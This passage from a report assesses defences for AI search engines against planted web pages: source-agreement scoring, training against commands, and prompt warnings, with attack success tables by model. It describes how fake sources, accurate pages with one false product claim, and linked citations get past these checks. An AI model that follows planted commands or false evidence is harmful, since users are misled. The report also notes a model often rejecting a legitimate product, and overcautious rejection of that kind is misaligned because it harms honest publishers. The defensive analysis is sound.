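The system scores each pair of sources by how often they agree on the same claim, minus how often one source's position on a claim matches the other's position on a different claim. Two sources that contradict every claim agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score 0 with each other. Two careful sources might agree 90% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different claims, which gives 0.4. The system then averages each source's scores, drops the sources with low averages and writes the answer from the rest.

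In the main tests, each question had seven sources: four reliable ones, one that was correct but thin, and two that gave a wrong answer, one of which also contained an injected command. On questions that people had typed into Google, the method answered 72.3% correctly, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary summary and 38.6% for keeping only the claims that most sources supported. It costs about $0.07 per question at commercial prices, which is a lot for a free search engine. An operator could instead run it on a sample of questions and use the results to build up a reputation for each site.

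Jiang and colleagues also added four colluding sources that contradicted every claim. Majority scoring rewarded the colluders and ranked a malicious source above the truthful ones, whereas the new score gave the colluders almost no reward.

A seller's fake sources, however, would support some claims and contradict others in a shared pattern, which the score rewards. The proof that honest sources score best assumes that sources form their judgements independently once the truth is fixed, and this assumption fails for three pages by one author.

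The planted pages could also be accurate about nearly everything. In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues kept the background facts in their planted pages verifiable and made the false claim only about the product. Such a page would agree with honest sources on most claims, so it might easily remain among the chatbot's sources, along with its one false claim. To catch that claim, a system would have to check each claim about a product separately, including whether the sources behind it are independent. Chen and colleagues recommend this check, as well as tracing citations back to see whether they lead to real evidence.

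### Training and warning the model

Developers can train a model to ignore commands in retrieved text by showing it pages that contain commands and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's request. Recent models are good at this, as SearchGEO showed when hidden commands almost always failed. Operators can lower the risk further by extracting only the text that visitors can see.

This training does little against a page that gives no commands. Chen and colleagues argue that current safety training protects against malicious instructions, while the attacks that still work change the evidence from which the model draws its conclusions. Anyone who buys a model for a search product should therefore ask for separate figures on how well it resists hidden commands and how well it resists false evidence.

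They also tested a warning in the system prompt, based on guidance from the security organisation OWASP. The warning ranks types of evidence by reliability, requires two or three independent sources before the model accepts a claim, and tells it to treat all web content as potentially hostile. The table shows attack success rates without and with the warning.

| Planted text | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniMax-M2.7 |
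|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 2.3% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Hidden false evidence | 18.2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One source with faked authority | 27.3% → 25.0% | 22.7% → 18.2% | 25.0% → 4.5% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 72.7% → 54.5% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 29.5% → 6.8% |
| Three sources linked by citations | 65.9% → 68.2% | 61.4% → 45.5% | 45.5% → 25.0% |
| All attacks | 31.4% → 24.6% | 20.1% → 12.9% | 17.4% → 6.1% |

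Adding a few sentences of warning to a prompt costs almost nothing, so most operators should probably do it. But the warning worked least well on Gemini 3 Flash, the model that needed it most, where it made almost no difference to the linked sources (the rise is one case out of 44). The warning calls for two or three independent sources, and three linked pages can seem to meet that requirement.

The software that runs the model also affects how often attacks succeed. When the researchers ran the same models inside the standard version of the assistant program OpenClaw, the success rate for faked authority fell by about half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash but rose from 27.3% to 59.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. They did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused these changes. An operator therefore has to test the model, prompt and program together, and repeat the test after changing any of them.

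Chen and colleagues measured false rejections only in their separate tests of add-ons for AI assistants, so the warning's effect on honest but little-known products is unknown. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often rejected the real OpenClaw even without such a warning, so a stricter model could easily harm new products.

Checking the finished answer is unlikely to help much. Zhang and colleagues compared reports that named products they had invented with clean reports on the same questions. These pairs were more alike than clean reports on different questions within a topic. That is a lenient baseline, and repeated clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer one. Still, an operator normally has no clean version to compare with, and one added sentence changes a long report very little.

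The large companies add their own defences, such as Google's spam policy and Microsoft's protections against planted memories in Copilot. SearchGEO doesn't measure these, because it ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a plain search loop that the researchers built, without any filters the companies' chatbots add.

### Matching the defence to the text

The table is a judgement from the results above. "Faked agreement" means several planted pages that back one another up.

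| Defence | Optimised strings | Hidden instructions | Persuasive rewriting | Faked agreement | Cost to small honest publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Good against gibberish, weaker against RAF | Poor if fluent | None | None | Low if the operator sets the threshold on its own catalogue |
| Word list | Uneven | Only if a listed word appears | Uneven | Poor | Ordinary words trigger it |
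| Judge that reads each page | Good | Little tested | Good against forceful sales talk, poor against a confident tone | Poor, since it sees one page at a time | High when the catalogue differs from the one used for tuning |
| Ranker trained against GEO | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Good in its own tests | Little tested | May punish honest improvements |
| Blocking user-written sites | Only on those sites | Only on those sites | Only on those sites | Partial | Removes the forums where customers mention them |
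| Comparing sources | Good if planted pages are few | Good if planted pages are few | Good on facts, weak on recommendations | Poor | High for new products that few others have described |
| Extracting only visible text | None | Good | None | None | Low |
| Training against commands | Unclear | Good | None | None | Low |
| Warning in the prompt | Untested | Good | Depends on the model | Partial at best | Unknown, may increase false rejections |

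The drawbacks in the last column affect small sources more than large ones. A large brand has hundreds of independent reviews, so it can pass a test of agreement even if a filter removes its own page. If a potter has only one website and a few mentions on a forum, a badly tuned judge can remove the website and a blocklist can remove the mentions, which leaves the system with no evidence that the pottery exists. The potter will probably never learn why, because they can't tell whether the chatbot left out their page or never found it.

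An operator can limit this damage by lowering a suspicious page's rank instead of deleting the page, and by recording the reason and letting the publisher appeal. The operator should also test every defence on honest pages before launch, including pages about new products and pages recently rewritten to be clearer, and count how many drop out of the answers.
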